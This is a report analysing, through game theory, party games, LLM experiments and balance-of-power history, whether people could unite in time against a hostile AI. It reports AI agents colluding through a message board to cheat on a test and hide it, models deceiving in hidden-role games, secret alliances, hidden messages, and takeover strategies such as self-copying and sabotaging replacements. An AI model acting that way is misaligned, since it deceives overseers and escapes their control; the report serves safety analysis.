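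On a simplified map with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues proved that disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium. Each player takes one unclaimed centre, everyone disbands in the same agreed year, and the others punish anyone who cheats. All players do better if the agreed year is earlier. The agreement can fail only if that year is two years before the end, because a cheater may have time to seize undefended centres while the others don't have time to retaliate.

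The experiments used language models from 2023, with the same model playing all seven powers for ten game years. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 steadily disarmed, and GPT-4 achieved the highest joint welfare. Many of the other models did no better than a program that moved at random. The models captured far fewer centres from each other than in ordinary Diplomacy.

Mukobi and colleagues then added a player designed to exploit the others. It behaved like GPT-4 until the other powers were down to ten units or three years had passed, then switched to a program trained for conquest. Later it disarmed again to collect points. Even one such player profited at the others' expense. The victims kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had begun attacking, and they failed to organise a defence.

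This is some evidence for claim C, that humans will not unite in time, though it comes from models that are now far out of date. It also shows that shared gains do not remove the incentive to attack, since the exploiter could have prospered in peace but did better by waiting for the others to disarm.

Later researchers have used the game for other purposes. *DSGBench* (2025) includes it in a set of strategy games for testing language models. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae had Gemma 4 31B play all seven powers. Joint welfare was higher when the powers could exchange real messages than when they were silent or received random ones.

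In some games, three powers used one language, four used another, and software translated between them. Average welfare stayed fairly stable, but conflict was more common in games where the software more often turned "disarmament" into "armament" (a correlation of 0.34). Mohammed and colleagues did not add an exploiter, so their games don't show whether newer models would defend themselves better.

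### What states want

In some ways, states are more like the powers in Welfare Diplomacy than those in the original game. They seldom disappear, and they can trade to their mutual benefit. A country can be rich and safe without being the strongest, and most governments would rather lose rank than see their country cease to exist. Scholars of international relations also use "kingmaker" for a weaker state that can tip the balance between great powers. Unlike Ana, such a state has to live with the winner afterwards, so it has good reason to care who wins.

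Caring about second place can also weaken an alliance against the leader. In the chess version of the chip-taking game, the champion might offer Ben a truce in return for help against Cleo. Ben should refuse if only first place counts, because he would lose the final duel, but he might accept if second place is also worth a lot to him. A government that expects an AI to win could similarly try to get on good terms with it early.

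States also have no agreed last turn. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how much this matters to language models. In each period, every player secretly chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another attacked. Peace was better for everyone than attacking each other. Four models, including GPT-5, each played 20 games under every condition.

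| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, told there were ten periods | 100% |

All the games could last at most ten periods, so the rise from 65% to 100% came from the players knowing the end date. The models reasoned that both sides should attack in the tenth period, so there was no point in keeping the peace in the ninth, and so on back to the start. The figure for three players may be higher simply because there is one more player who might attack, which could account for a rise to as much as 79%.

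Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave like these models. But the result illustrates a difficulty that ordinary diplomacy mostly avoids because it usually has no known last turn. If governments came to believe that an AI, or a rival that controlled one, would soon settle everything, they would have a last turn to reason back from.

### Whether fear would unite people

Fear of extinction should make people harder to recruit than players in a board game. In the earlier example of an AI and two rivals, B could expect 0.35 from an alliance with C, and the AI offered B 0.45 to switch sides. Suppose the AI might win and then dispose of B. If being disposed of is no worse for B than getting nothing, B should refuse when the chance of it is above 22%. If B counts it as a loss of 1, the limit falls to 7%. An AI would have to be very trustworthy, or seem so, to win allies who valued their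 lives that highly.

That argument assumes that B's choice puts B in danger. The danger from helping an AI might instead fall on everyone. Suppose ten countries can each make a profitable deal with an AI. A deal is worth 1 to the country that makes it and adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction. If each country values its survival at 50, the added risk from its own deal lowers its expected value by only 0.5, so it gains by going ahead whatever the others do. When all ten go ahead, each gains 1 and loses 5. They all fear extinction, and each would have been better off if all ten had refused.

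A larger country would have more reason to refuse. If its deal added ten points to the risk instead of one, it would lose 5 to gain 1. A binding agreement among all ten countries would also solve the problem. But a government that thinks the risk is exaggerated would consider only the profit, and an AI might need only one or two such partners.

Shared fear is therefore a much stronger argument against claim D, that an AI can win allies, when the AI asks for help with an open attack than when the help looks like ordinary business, such as renting out computing power or buying a useful service. Much of the disagreement about claim C is about which of these two situations to expect.

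### Results that would change with the prize

The poker professionals were dividing a fixed sum. If a sponsor had instead paid all of them a bonus if Pluribus lost, colluding would have been worthwhile. The colluding programs in Mazrooei and colleagues' experiment gained about as much per hand as Pluribus did from its skill, so collusion might well have eliminated Pluribus's profit.

In So Long Sucker, each AI was trying to be the only survivor. If a win for any AI had counted as a win for all three, they would have had no reason to attack each other, and the human win rate would probably have been lower. That version would also be a better test of Karnofsky's argument.

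The chess results also look different if survival counts as success. In Jerusalem, the bot that started without a rook won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. If humanity only needs to avoid defeat, the human side succeeded in 13 of the 31 games, or 42%, although it won only 16%. But a rogue AI might also only need to avoid defeat, for example by keeping one copy running somewhere. By that standard, the bot succeeded in 26 games.

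## When players do not know who is on which side

In Jerusalem, everyone who faced the rook-odds bot knew that it was the opponent. A coalition can oppose only a player it has identified. In the real contest, people will usually know which participants are AIs, but they may not know which of those AIs would turn on their users, or which people have already made a deal with one. Claim C, that humans will not unite against an AI in time, could come true simply because they cannot tell whom to unite against.

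Dimitry Davidoff created the party game Mafia, also known as Werewolf, in 1986. It sets a small informed team against a large uninformed majority. In their paper *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) asked how big the hidden team must be to have a reasonable chance of winning.

### Why a small hidden team can win

In their version, the mafia members know one another, while the other players, the citizens, know only their own roles. Every day, the surviving players talk and then vote out one player, whose role becomes public. Every night, the mafia secretly eliminate a citizen. The citizens win if they get rid of every mafia member while some citizens are still alive. Players care only whether their team wins, so unlike players in Diplomacy or So Long Sucker, they have no selfish reason to break an alliance.

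Citizens with no information about who is in the mafia can do no better than to vote out players at random. To keep the mafia from influencing the choice, all players announce a number at the same moment. They add up the numbers and divide by the number of players, and the remainder determines who is voted out. The result is random as long as at least one player chooses a number at random. A cleverer scheme wouldn't help, because the mafia could follow it exactly as the citizens do.

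Suppose one mafia member hides among 100 players. Their chance of surviving the first vote is 99/100. Two players leave each day, so their chance of surviving the second vote is 97/98, and so on down to 1/2. Multiplying these gives them about an 8% chance of lasting to the end. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) shows that this chance is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of players. If ten mafia members hide among the 100, about one should remain at the end.

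The citizens lose players at night as well as by day, so the mafia's share keeps growing. Starting with 100 mafia members among 10,000 players, Migdał's approximation gives these averages:

| Players left | Mafia members left | Mafia share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |

Braverman and colleagues simulated the game and found that the two sides are evenly matched when the mafia number about 0.643 times the square root of the number of players. That is about 6 in a game of 100 and 64 in a game of 10,000. Migdał's exact formula gives a mafia of 6 in a game of 100 a 46% chance of winning, and a mafia of 7 a 53% chance. For 10,000 players, it puts the even point at 67. A mafia equal to the square root of the number of players wins about 70% of the time. So when the number of players grows a hundredfold, the mafia needs to grow only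 about tenfold to keep an even chance, and the share of players it needs falls from more than 6% to less than 1%.

The square root arises because the citizens act in only half of the rounds. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if the majority acts in a fraction *α* of the rounds, the fight is roughly even when the hidden team numbers about *R*^*α*, where *R* is the number of players. Yao (2008) proved this in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*. With 10,000 players, a majority that acts in a quarter of the rounds is roughly evenly matched with a hidden team on the order of ten, compared with a hundred if it acts in half of them. Governments that take months to agree on a response to an AI that acts every day would be in a similar position.

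These results leave out everything players might learn from watching each other. In Migdał's experience, strangers usually do eliminate someone more or less at random, such as a person who is always nervous. People who know each other very well can pick up much fainter signals.

### What a detective changes

Many versions of Mafia include a detective, a citizen who secretly learns each night whether one chosen player belongs to the mafia. Braverman and colleagues proved that with even a single detective in the game, the mafia must grow in proportion to the number of players to keep a comparable chance of winning. With enough detectives, the citizens usually win even when almost half of the players are mafia.

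Exposing mafia members is not enough to beat a large team, because a detective typically survives only long enough to check about half of them. If 1,000 mafia members hide among 10,000 players, exposing half still leaves 500, far more than the mafia needs to win.

Finding out who can be trusted is more useful. In the strategy that Braverman and colleagues propose, the detective lists the players found to be citizens and sends each of them the list in an encrypted message. The detective then asks to be voted out, which makes the detective's role public and proves the list genuine. From then on, the trusted citizens decide each vote among themselves, as the mafia do at night. Players gain little by falsely claiming to be the detective, because the citizens eliminate everyone who claims the role.

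Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, found the first provably best strategies for a game with a detective, in the case of a single mafia member. Every player sends one message, and a cryptographic procedure publishes all the messages without revealing who sent which. The detective's message lists the other players in random order, encrypted so that those players can reveal it only by cooperating, one name at a time. The citizens vote out players from the front of the list while the detective secretly checks players from the back. The citizens therefore never vote out somebody the detective has cleared, and the mafia member still doesn't know whom to kill.

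The mafia member could send a fake detective's message, but that leaves only two suspects. The citizens vote out one of them and, if they guessed wrong, vote out the other the next day. In a game of 100, the lone mafia member wins about 16% of the time without a detective and about 1.5% with one. (The first figure is twice the 8% above because Brand ends the game as soon as the citizens lose their majority.) The method doesn't carry over directly to games with two or more mafia members, since one can pose as a citizen while another poses as the detective. Nobody has yet proved what the best play is in those games.

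Both strategies need messages that the mafia cannot read or forge, so a hidden side that could break the citizens' encryption would defeat both. Braverman and colleagues also describe a cruder method that needs no secret messages. After confirming that more than half of the surviving players are citizens, the detective publishes their names, and those players outvote everybody else. The risk is that the mafia kill the detective first.

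The nearest real equivalent of a detective would be a test that shows whether an AI would betray the people it works for. The game's detective is never wrong, but a real test can be, especially if the AI behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Still, the mathematics suggests using even a slow test to build up a group of AIs that people have good reason to trust. Such a group could be more useful than a list of a few AIs that they don't trust.

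Mafia also assigns each player's role separately, whereas AIs come in copies. Suppose 10,000 agents are copies of ten models, 1,000 of each, and one model is disloyal. If people judge every agent individually, the 1,000 hidden players will almost certainly win. If people instead shut down every copy of a model at once, the game has only ten players, and a single hidden player among ten wins about 25% of the time. But each wrong guess then removes 1,000 loyal agents.

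### Conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower

In the theorists' models, the mafia do little except imitate citizens. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) uses a richer game, Blood on the Clocktower, in which the hidden team has to invent a story and keep it consistent over several in-game days. Like Mafia, it has a good majority, an evil minority whose members know each other, a vote each day and a killing each night. But every player has a special role, and many roles supply clues. Good players win by executing the lead evil player, the Demon. They have to put their clues together knowing that some come from liars and that the rules make others false.

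Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, spent about $20,000 running 386 games to rank AI models. In each game, copies of one model made up the entire good team and copies of another made up the entire evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). With that gap, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to win about 92% of games between the two.

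In one game, Astra played the evil side against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets a clue about who is evil. The Baron, a teammate whose power did not depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it of being evil. The Demon did so, and the good players executed the Baron. Then a good player with the power to learn an executed player's role announced that the Baron had been evil. The good players concluded that the Demon really was the Investigator, and it became their most trusted player. It kept killing at night until its side won.

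The good players had an accurate clue but drew the wrong inference from it. A correct accusation is evidence that the accuser is honest only if liars are less likely than honest players to accuse a liar, and a team willing to sacrifice a member can exploit anyone who forgets this. People who judge an AI by whether its warnings about other AIs prove true would face the same problem.

The sacrifice made sense because the Baron would win if its team won, even if it died. A group of AIs with different goals would find it harder to get one of its members to sacrifice itself.

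A model can rank highly by deceiving well, by being hard to deceive, or both, so Astra's lead doesn't show whether better models help liars more than they help those trying to catch them. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the results, reports that OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic came from the good side, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence, and that the two companies' models were almost equal as liars. If so, progress over these months improved models' ability to detect deception at least as much as their ability to conspire.

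No humans played in these games, and every copy was told which team it was on. The experiment therefore shows that current models can run a conspiracy, but not that they would choose to join one or that it would deceive people. It also can't show whether copies favour each other, because a player's copies were always its teammates. Putting copies of the same model on both teams would test that. If an evil Astra spared the good Astras, or a good one shielded an evil one, loyalty to copies would be the likely explanation.

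Nobody appears to have published a comparable set of games between people and the models of late 2026. The nearest work compares models with records of human play. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, a thesis from November 2025, did this for Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. It found that the models were better at talking than at planning. Its finding about planning is probably obsolete, because it was published before any of the models in Patel's ranking came out.

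A model can also do well in such games without working out what the other players want. Mittal (2026) points out in *Triadic Werewolf* that a good feel for language can be enough when every clue leads to a single hidden side. Mittal therefore added a third role, the Jester, which in party versions of the game wins by getting voted out. Suspicious behaviour then no longer means that a player is a werewolf. Many real actors also look suspicious without being hostile, since a company may hide what its AI is doing for ordinary commercial reasons.

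### Whether AIs collude when they can

Unlike Pluribus's copies, language models can propose an alliance in plain words. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), four AI players competed, and one was offered private messages or private advice that it could share with a partner of its choice. The player was told that this was secret and unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models tested accepted at least 98% of the time.

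Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused help when the offer mentioned unfairness. When the offer described the same help neutrally, they accepted it between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of help. An AI looking for accomplices would presumably choose the neutral wording.

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models continue playing with these alliances in place. Partners protected each other, and the gap between their scores and the outsiders' widened. The outsiders were also AIs, so the models were favouring their partners over other players, not AIs over people. An alliance formed only if both sides agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of private advice but nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner. Claude refused the invitations, so only 3% of those alliances formed.

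The experimenters gave these players a way to collude, but agents have also found their own ways. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated through a message board to cheat on a test and hide the cheating. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the investigator Ajeya Cotra agreed that even agents that had already solved the test took part. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an earlier case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI agents pooled their answers on an obscure German wiki.

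This is better evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that AIs will coordinate than anything in So Long Sucker, probably because one agent's success on the test did not reduce another's. AIs trying to divide up the world's resources would be in a situation somewhere between the test and So Long Sucker.

### Why misaligned AIs might ally against people

Some people hope to stay safe by playing AIs off against each other. If several AIs have goals that conflict with ours, those goals probably conflict with one another too, so each might help us restrain the rest. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail, and compares our position to that of a member of a small tribe dealing with two rival colonial powers.

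The tribesman offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the two powers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. But they meet each other much more often than either meets him. Between his visits, the power he approached uses his offer as a bargaining chip, and the other works out his plan and makes a better offer. The two powers feel no loyalty to each other, but they divide the territory between them because they get through many more rounds of negotiation than he does.

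AIs that think and write much faster than people would have the same advantage. In *Cooperate to Compete*, AIs reached agreement with each other more often than with humans. The essay also suggests more speculative reasons why AIs might cooperate with each other. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices and cooperate without communicating. They might inspect each other's code to check that a promise was sincere, or jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of all their goals. The essay assumes that people still don't know how to read an AI's goals from its code or write down their own, so they couldn't join such a treaty.

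The argument from speed is the most persuasive of these because it requires nothing new, but it assumes that the AIs can talk freely. People could limit contact between AIs, though this would make them much less useful. According to the essay, AIs could still hide messages in ordinary text, and at least one attempt to keep agents apart has failed, in the case of the message board.

### Why they might compete or inform on each other

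An AI that wants the world's resources for its own purpose has as much to fear from another ambitious AI as from people, and perhaps more. If such AIs won together, whichever ended up strongest could get rid of the others. Each member of the alliance would therefore have reason to strike first, and would know that the others did too. They would also have reason to sabotage newer models, including their own replacements.

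By informing on the others, an AI could remove a competitor and earn people's trust. Suppose ten AIs plan a takeover that has an even chance of success and would give each of them a tenth of the prize. On average, each can expect 5% of the prize. A reliable promise of 6% to the first one that confesses would be better, and once the promise is public, each has to worry that another will confess first. Competition authorities use the same method against price-fixing cartels when they spare the first firm to come forward from punishment.

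This works only if the AIs believe that people will reward informers, and if people can check what an informer tells them. The essay on misaligned AIs argues that checking would probably fail, because a superintelligent informer could lie convincingly. This objection is strong when the informer offers a supposed solution to a technical problem that people don't understand, but much weaker when it reveals a hidden message board or a stolen password, which people can check directly.

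A commenter on the essay thought it had the alliances wrong. The commenter expected AIs that share some human values to gather around humanity as their natural meeting point, and the fully misaligned ones to unite only in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs are at least partly aligned, and on whether they can tell which kind the others are, as in a game of Mafia.

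None of the experiments directly tests whether players would inform on others. The evil players in Clocktower could not change sides, and Zeng and Rudzicz studied whether models would refuse a secret alliance, not whether they would report one.

A plot among AIs could be much more likely to stay secret if the AIs are copies of one another. Suppose twenty AIs join a plot and each has a 5% chance of informing on the rest. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret 36% of the time. If they are copies that all decide alike, it stays secret 95% of the time. However, copies are also easier to shut down together once people have caught one of them.

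## How real international politics compares

Once people have detected a hostile AI, they still need enough power to stop it. In international politics, power rests largely on resources such as money, factories, soldiers and, increasingly, computing hardware. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) models international politics as a game about resources alone, which makes it easy to compare with the games in earlier sections.

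### The half-of-resources threshold

In the model, each state holds part of a fixed supply of one resource, which it wants more of and also fights with. A group with more than half of the supply can defeat everyone else and divide the losers' holdings. So a state that holds more than half by itself can take everything. The others can block any state that holds less than half, provided they all join against it.

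Leaders in the model want more resources but put survival first, so before joining a war they consider what their partners could do to them afterwards. Suppose A holds 40% of the resources, B 35% and C 25%, and A and B plan to divide C. C can save itself by giving A 10 points, which brings A to exactly 50%. B now has to refuse any war in which A gains something, because A would pass half and could then conquer B too. A has no reason to fight a war in which only B gains. A cannot attack alone either, because B and C together also hold 50%.

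Niou and Ordeshook distinguish a world in which no state is in danger of being eliminated from one in which no state is in danger of losing resources. In this example, C survived but had to give up some of its resources.

Some states lack even that protection. If four states hold 40%, 35%, 22% and 3%, any two of the larger three have a majority, and the smallest can't turn a losing alliance into a winning one, so the others have no reason to save it. Niou and Ordeshook's later paper, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, concludes only that a balance of power protects the sovereignty of states in at least one abstract world.

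Diplomacy has almost the same threshold, since a player needs 18 centres to win, the smallest number above half the total. In the earlier example, France had 17 centres and was in the same position as A after C's gift.

The threshold is half only if a unit of resources is worth the same in anyone's hands. If an AI gets *k* times as much out of each unit as its opponents do, it needs a share of only

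1/(1 + *k*),

or a third if it is twice as effective. Chess offers a rough idea of what skill is worth. By the usual point values, a side that starts without a rook has 47% of the material on the board, and a side without its queen has 43%. Leela's bots can overcome the first deficit against strong players and the second, in fast games, against most people. Superhuman skill at chess therefore makes up for a deficit of several percentage points, which is far from what Hoel's lone conqueror would need. Skill may be worth much more outside chess, where a clever player can invent new pieces.

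An advantage for defenders would raise the share of all resources that a state needs before it can conquer the others. If an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to win, that share is two thirds.

### Leads that compound

Treating resources as a fixed total works for most of the games in this report. In chess, armies only shrink. In the Pluribus matches, every player started each hand with the same number of chips, so nobody could use past winnings to put pressure on the others. In Diplomacy, a player can extend a lead, but only by taking a centre that someone else held or wanted. But a real economy can grow without taking anything from anyone.

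Suppose an AI and the people and companies that work with it control 5% of the world's resources. Suppose also that this bloc doubles every year, while everyone else grows by 3%. These rates are invented, and no large economy has ever doubled in a year. The last column shows what share of the rest of the world would have to unite to match the bloc if the remainder stayed neutral.

| Year | AI bloc's share of the total | Share of the rest needed to match it |
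|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 28% | 39% |
| 4 | 43% | 75% |
| 5 | 59% | impossible |

If the bloc starts with a share *s* and grows at a yearly rate *g* while the rest grow at *h*, it reaches half after

ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))

years. In the example this is about 4.4 years, which is all the time a blocking coalition has. Starting with a tenth as much would give the others another three and a half years. Slowing the bloc's growth from 100% a year to 50% would help about as much.

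The table also shows that claim C, that humans will not unite in time, depends partly on how many of them must unite. In the first year, one large country could match the bloc alone. By the fourth, three quarters of the rest would have to agree, and a few neutral countries could decide the outcome. The delay makes the task of organising fourteen times bigger, whereas waiting a few moves in chess or poker does not.

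### Whether rivals unite

When one state grows strong, others can balance against it by arming or forming alliances, or they can bandwagon, which means joining the stronger side. Political scientists have argued for decades about which is more common. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, sets out the main positions. Kenneth Waltz held that states balance against power, and Stephen Walt held that they balance against threats. The historian Paul Schroeder denied that balancing of any kind is the usual response.

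Schweller (1994) argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that a state that wants to change the existing order may join the stronger side to share in its gains. Italy did this when it entered the Second World War in June 1940, with France already close to defeat.

Europe provides the best evidence for balancing. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions often formed against a power that threatened to dominate Europe. Coalitions formed much less often against the leading sea power. When its lead grew, they became rarer and smaller, and more states allied with it than against it.

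Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what the leading powers wanted. Land powers threatened to take their neighbours' territory, whereas sea powers mostly wanted access to markets. An AI company that grows by selling useful services looks more like a sea power, so on this evidence it might meet little resistance even with an enormous lead. But governments that accepted Britain's lead at sea could expect to survive it, perhaps correctly, and the same judgement about an AI could be a fatal mistake.

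The record outside modern Europe gives less support to the expectation that states will unite. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies, two of them on Rome's rise.

| States | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and its neighbours | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region until Babylon and the Medes destroyed it |
| Greek cities and Persia | fifth century BCE | An alliance of Greek cities drove back the Persian invasion |
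| Kingdoms of ancient India | about 600–232 BCE | One kingdom, Magadha, conquered most of the others |
| Ancient China | until 221 BCE | Qin conquered all six of its main rivals |
| Rome and the Mediterranean | from about 200 BCE | Rome came to rule the whole region |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztec and Inca empires, and later European ones, ruled large areas |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China usually led, and most neighbours accepted this |

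The Greek case is the only one in which the weaker states clearly stopped the strongest one before it could dominate them. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) covers the same eight cases and concludes that they contradict any theory that predicts a tendency towards balance. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviews four books on the subject and also finds strong evidence that balance is not the normal condition of international politics.

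Scholars chose these eight cases rather than sampling them at random, and great empires leave more records than failed attempts at empire, so we can't use the table to estimate how often would-be conquerors succeed. But it does show that we can't confidently assume threatened states will unite just because they ought to.

The Greek case also shows that a coalition need not include everyone. A monument to the victory lists only 31 of the several hundred cities in the Greek world, and some of the others fought for Persia. Fiammenghi points out that scholars disagree about whether to count such cases as balancing. If one state matches a rising power while three others do nothing, most states have failed to balance. For claim C, however, it matters more that the power was matched.

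### Napoleon's opponents

*Balancing, Stability, and War* argues that Napoleonic France threatened the stability of the international system at least as much as the Soviet Union did after 1945. Yet, according to the paper, states balanced against the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War but against Napoleon only at the end of his wars, from 1813 to 1815.

Earlier coalitions against France had always lacked an important power. In 1805, Austria and Russia fought France while Prussia stayed out. After France won, Prussia accepted Napoleon's offer of Hanover. In 1806 Prussia went to war with France, but Austria had already made peace, and the Prussian army collapsed within weeks. Russia then became France's ally. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain did not all fight France at once until 1813, and within a year Napoleon had lost the throne.

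This defeat had many causes, including the loss of Napoleon's army in Russia in 1812. Still, one of the best generals in history won for years against opponents who mostly came one or two at a time, then lost to all of them together. In the notation of the first section, his chance of beating divided opponents (*a*) was high, his chance of beating united ones (*b*) was much lower, and the chance that they would unite (*u*) was small for a long time. The coalition could learn from its failures because defeated states usually survived to try again, which might not be true in a war against an AI.

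### Why balancing fails

States that would all benefit from stopping a leader may each leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Suppose any three of five states can stop the leader. Success is worth 10 to every state, including those that stay out, and each state that joins loses 4. If the states decide separately, a state's help matters only when exactly two of the other four join. Even in the most favourable case, where each of the others is equally likely to join or not, this happens 37.5% of the time. Joining then gains a state 3.75 on average, which is less than the 4 it loses, so every state stays out.

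Once an agreement names the three members, each knows that the coalition will fail without it, so joining means giving up 4 to gain 10. Nobody has to enforce the agreement. The five states were already able to stop the leader, but they needed to settle which three would do it.

Distrust between allies may reduce free riding. Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* models enemies who ally against a common threat. Rivalry within the alliance leads its members to commit more resources to the fight, so they are more likely to win. Weaker members commit a larger share of their resources than stronger ones, which reverses the economist Mancur Olson's well-known argument that small allies leave the burden to large ones. If the model is right, the United States and China could be effective allies against an AI without trusting each other, though they would still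 have to form the alliance first.

Recognizing a threat late is more dangerous when leads compound. Suppose the other countries in the growth example take the AI bloc seriously only when it reaches a quarter of all resources. They then have about 20 months before it passes half. If they spend the first year negotiating, the bloc grows to 39%, and a coalition needs almost two thirds of the remaining resources to match it.

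Fiammenghi's own theory suggests that states might have good reasons to react slowly. In the first of its three stages, a state that gains power also gains security, because it can recruit allies and deter rivals. In the second, it is so strong that its allies desert it and its opponents mobilise. If it survives this and grows strong enough, it reaches the third stage, in which no group can defeat it and the others give in and join it. An AI bloc with 5% of the world's resources would probably be in the first stage, and so an attractive partner. At the growth rate in the example, the second stage might last only a year or two.

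A rising power can also use side payments to keep its rivals apart, as Napoleon did with Hanover. Qin bribed officials in rival states and made separate deals with their rulers, and the alliances against it kept breaking up. Fiammenghi considers whether a dominant state could keep its opponents from balancing against it by giving them benefits. Local allies or recruits made up most of the army in many European conquests besides Cortés's, including the conquest of much of India.

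These failures make each other worse. A government that thinks the danger is years away will accept little in return for its cooperation, and one that expects others to do the fighting has less to lose by taking a bribe.

### What unity buys

If people united, they could easily pool their resources, but it is less obvious that they could combine their skill. Chess players have tested this by letting thousands of people vote on one side's moves.

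In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played such a game against a team called the World, with a day for each move. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, and over 5,000 voted on a typical move (Nielsen 2007, *Kasparov versus the World*). Many were weak players. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, and moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got up to 10% of the vote.

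Kasparov won, but only after 62 moves, and said the game had taken more energy than any other in his career. He often couldn't tell who was ahead, and he gained a decisive advantage only after move 51. He also read the World's plans, which it discussed in public, an advantage that opponents rarely get.

Nielsen credits much of the World's success to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old American champion who was one of its four official advisers. Most of the experts ignored the public forum where ordinary voters discussed the game. Krush read it, picked out the best ideas and corresponded with stronger players. She also published a tree of possible moves and replies, with the arguments for and against each, so people stopped wasting time on lines others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World played every move she recommended.

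A vote without someone in this role can easily go wrong even if most voters are sensible. Suppose 40% of them favour an attack on the left, 35% favour an attack on the right, and the rest want to defend. The attack on the left wins the first vote. If a few people change their minds the next day, the team switches to the right, leaving both attacks half done.

Before Kasparov's game, another former world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a World team that was much less coordinated. The comparison supports Nielsen's explanation, but the voters and opponents also differed, and one game for each system is very little evidence. In 2025, more than 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen in an online game, again by voting, with a day for each move. Large groups can therefore avoid losing to the best human player, at least when they have plenty of time.

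In Nielsen's judgement, the 1999 team was arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his best. That is remarkable for a crowd of amateurs, but it is still roughly the level of the best human. Kasparov's rating was about 2850 and Stockfish 14's about 3550. Ratings for people and programs aren't strictly comparable, but at face value the gap means a player of Kasparov's strength would expect to score less than 2% against the program. Uniting might therefore give people the judgement of their best strategists, while an AI's judgement could be much better. A human coalition's gains would then have to come mostly from its resources.

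The World teams also had an easier task than a coalition of governments. All the voters wanted the same side to win, and Kasparov could not divide them by offering some of them a share of his victory. We can therefore learn something about *b* from these games, but nothing about *u*. A coalition needs a trusted person or office to collect proposals and publish a common plan, and the games suggest that this is where preparation would help most. Setting that up before a crisis takes little effort.

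### How an AI differs from any state or player

States and human players share some limits that an AI doesn't have. A country can't double its population in a week, but an AI can copy itself as fast as it can find hardware to run on, and destroying one copy achieves little if others exist elsewhere. Copies that share a goal also have no reason to free ride on each other, so they could avoid a problem that often weakens human alliances.

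But copying also helps the defenders. People who capture one copy can put it in the same situation thousands of times and see what it does, which no general has ever been able to do with an enemy. A weakness they find in one copy probably exists in the others. People can also copy AIs they trust and run them on any hardware they control.

For now, people control nearly all the power stations, chip factories and data centres that any AI needs, so an AI bloc could double every year only if somebody kept supplying it. Countries under attack usually have no way to switch off the invading army. Early on, the AI's dependence on people favours humans more than any other difference does, but it weakens as the AI gains factories and machines that work without people.

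But cutting off an AI's hardware may require a broader coalition than defeating a state. Suppose copies of an AI are running in five countries, and each country has a 90% chance of shutting down its copies in time. If the chances are independent, all five succeed only 59% of the time. The 31 Greek cities that fought Persia could win without the others, but an AI might survive if even one country kept its data centres running.

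The same dependence could give people a place in a world with several powerful AIs. In a draft paper on whether one such AI or many will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest humans would be safer with many. If each AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably be hostile, but in a large population about a tenth would share them. Even among hostile AIs, people might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humans could become casualties of a long war between AIs.

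But in Niou and Ordeshook's model, the state with 3% of resources had no protection because no alliance needed it. Similarly, people could expect AIs to protect them for selfish reasons only as long as people controlled something that could decide which side won. Hardware is the most obvious candidate.

Governments, armies and companies on both sides of a conflict may also already be using copies of the same AI model, whereas Napoleon had no comparable presence inside the armies that opposed him. This makes it hard to count each side's resources. If the AI bloc holds 25% of the total and a third of everyone else's resources depend on systems that would side with it, it can already call on half. In the growth example, it would reach half after 2.8 years instead of 4.4, and its opponents might not know, since such allies can stay hidden. But if those systems are loyal to the people who use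 them, the human side has skill and speed as well as numbers.

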